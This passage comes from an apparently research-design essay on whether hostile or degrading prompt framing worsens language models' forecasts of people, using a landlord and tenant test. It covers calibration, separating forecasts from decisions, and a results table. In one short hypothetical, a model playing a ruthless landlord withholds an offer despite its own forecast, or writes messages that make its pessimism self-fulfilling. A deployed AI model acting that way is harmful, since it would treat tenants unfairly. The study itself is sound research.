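Recalibration can matter a great deal even without hostile framing. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 for the probability that biological hypotheses were true. Given a true and a false hypothesis, the models ranked the true one higher about three-quarters of the time. Yet their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. A team that looked only at Brier scores would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't tell true hypotheses from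 false ones.

If recalibration doesn't restore the score, the cause may be either lost information or random error. Averaging many runs tells them apart, as the last column shows, provided the errors are independent from run to run.

A more direct test is to change one fact and see how far the forecast moves. The team asks about the same tenant twice, once with a record of prompt replies and once with a record of silence. In the real data, the rates for these two records are 80% and 40%, a difference of 1.79 in log-odds. Lowering both forecasts by 20 points, to 60% and 20%, leaves that difference unchanged, but giving everyone 60% reduces it to zero. If the difference shrank sharply under the degrading description, that would mean the insult had replaced the tenant's record as the basis for the forecast.

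A smaller response to a fact isn't always worse, though, because models can give the fact too much weight. Igoe and colleagues found that models revised their probabilities more than the evidence justified. Zhang and colleagues inserted a sentence in which a student promised to cooperate, and it moved the forecasts 1.34 times as much as changing the student's previous move did. In the students' real behavior, the ratio was 0.35. A suspicious prompt that weakened the effect of promises might therefore improve these forecasts, so the team has to judge the model's response against the human data, not against its response to the neutral prompt.

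### Keeping forecasts apart from decisions

Research on opponent modeling, in which a model has to anticipate another player, shows why a model's decision about whether to send the offer can be a misleading sign of what it predicts. A team might be tempted to use the decision this way because a manager mainly wants to know what to do.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 agents adapted how deeply they reasoned to the sophistication of their opponents and outperformed human players. But good play doesn't require accurate forecasts. Xie and colleagues had models play hide-and-seek with two hiding places against computer programs whose true move probabilities the researchers knew. Training Qwen2.5 7B on good moves improved its results as hider and as seeker against the program it had trained on. In a small separate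 test, the trained model's forecasts of the opponent's moves had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

This is possible in the game because a seeker who thinks the opponent will probably hide on the left should look there whether the chance is 51% or 99%. Both forecasts lead to the same move, even though one of them could be very inaccurate.

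Bad decisions don't prove that the forecasts were bad. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used probes to read what three open models internally represented about an opponent's strategy in a simple repeated game. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best move given that information. The models' stated beliefs were usually less accurate than the probe readings, but acting on those beliefs would also have earned more than the models' actual play.

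Stronger models may have a different weakness. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 what its opponent believed, it chose the best move 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. The model was much better at using a correct belief than at inferring one from earlier moves. The comparison covers only 54 decisions, but it suggests that a team should test these two abilities separately.

The team should first ask the model for the probability that the tenant will reply, then score that forecast against whether the tenant does. It can record the recommended action in a separate conversation, because the action may not reflect the forecast. Suppose an offer is worth sending whenever the chance of a reply is above 10%. If a hostile prompt lowers the forecast from 80% to 20%, the model should still send the offer, so looking only at its decision would miss a much worse forecast. A model playing a ruthless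 landlord might also keep its forecast at 80% but withhold the offer because the character wants to evict the tenant.

The model that makes the forecasts also shouldn't write to the tenants. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o played with the students, and other models later forecast the recorded choices. The students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable chatbot and 54.5% with the extroverted one, so the chatbot's manner may well have affected their choices. If a hostile model wrote the offer, fewer tenants might answer, and the model's pessimistic forecasts would look accurate because its own message had helped make them come true.

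### What each result would mean

The results below are for the best-forecast instruction unless otherwise stated. Several could occur together, such as a general disruption and a hostile lean.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Only the in-character answers get worse | The framing changes the role-play. Asking for a best forecast avoids the damage. |
| The stamp-collecting landlord does as badly as the ruthless one | Playing any role costs accuracy, and hostility adds nothing. |
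| Forecasts about people and boilers get worse by the same amount | The framing disrupts the model in general. |
| Forecasts about people get worse by more, and recalibration restores them | The model leans toward expecting bad behavior but can still tell people apart. Past outcomes can correct it. |
| Recalibration doesn't restore them, but averaging many runs does | The framing makes the answers erratic. |
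| Neither restores them, and the tenant's record has too little influence | The model has lost individuation. This is the strongest support for the idea that dehumanizing language damages prediction. |
| Forecasts improve for hostile people and get worse for cooperative ones, and the ranking of people stays the same | The model's threshold has moved. Whether that helps depends on how common hostile people are. |
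| The model gets better at telling hostile people from cooperative ones | Wariness adds information, as the stronger rival hypothesis predicts. |
| The competitive role improves forecasts and the degrading description harms them | Rivalry and dehumanization have different effects, and a single "hostile" condition would have hidden both. |
| Forecasts stay the same, but the recommended actions become harsher | The framing affects decisions without making the model worse at predicting people. |
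| Nothing changes, the checks succeed and the margin of error excludes a specific loss of 0.015 | Any specific damage is smaller than that for this model and these people. |
| Nothing changes, but the model ignored the role or the test missed the swapped records | The experiment can't answer the question. |
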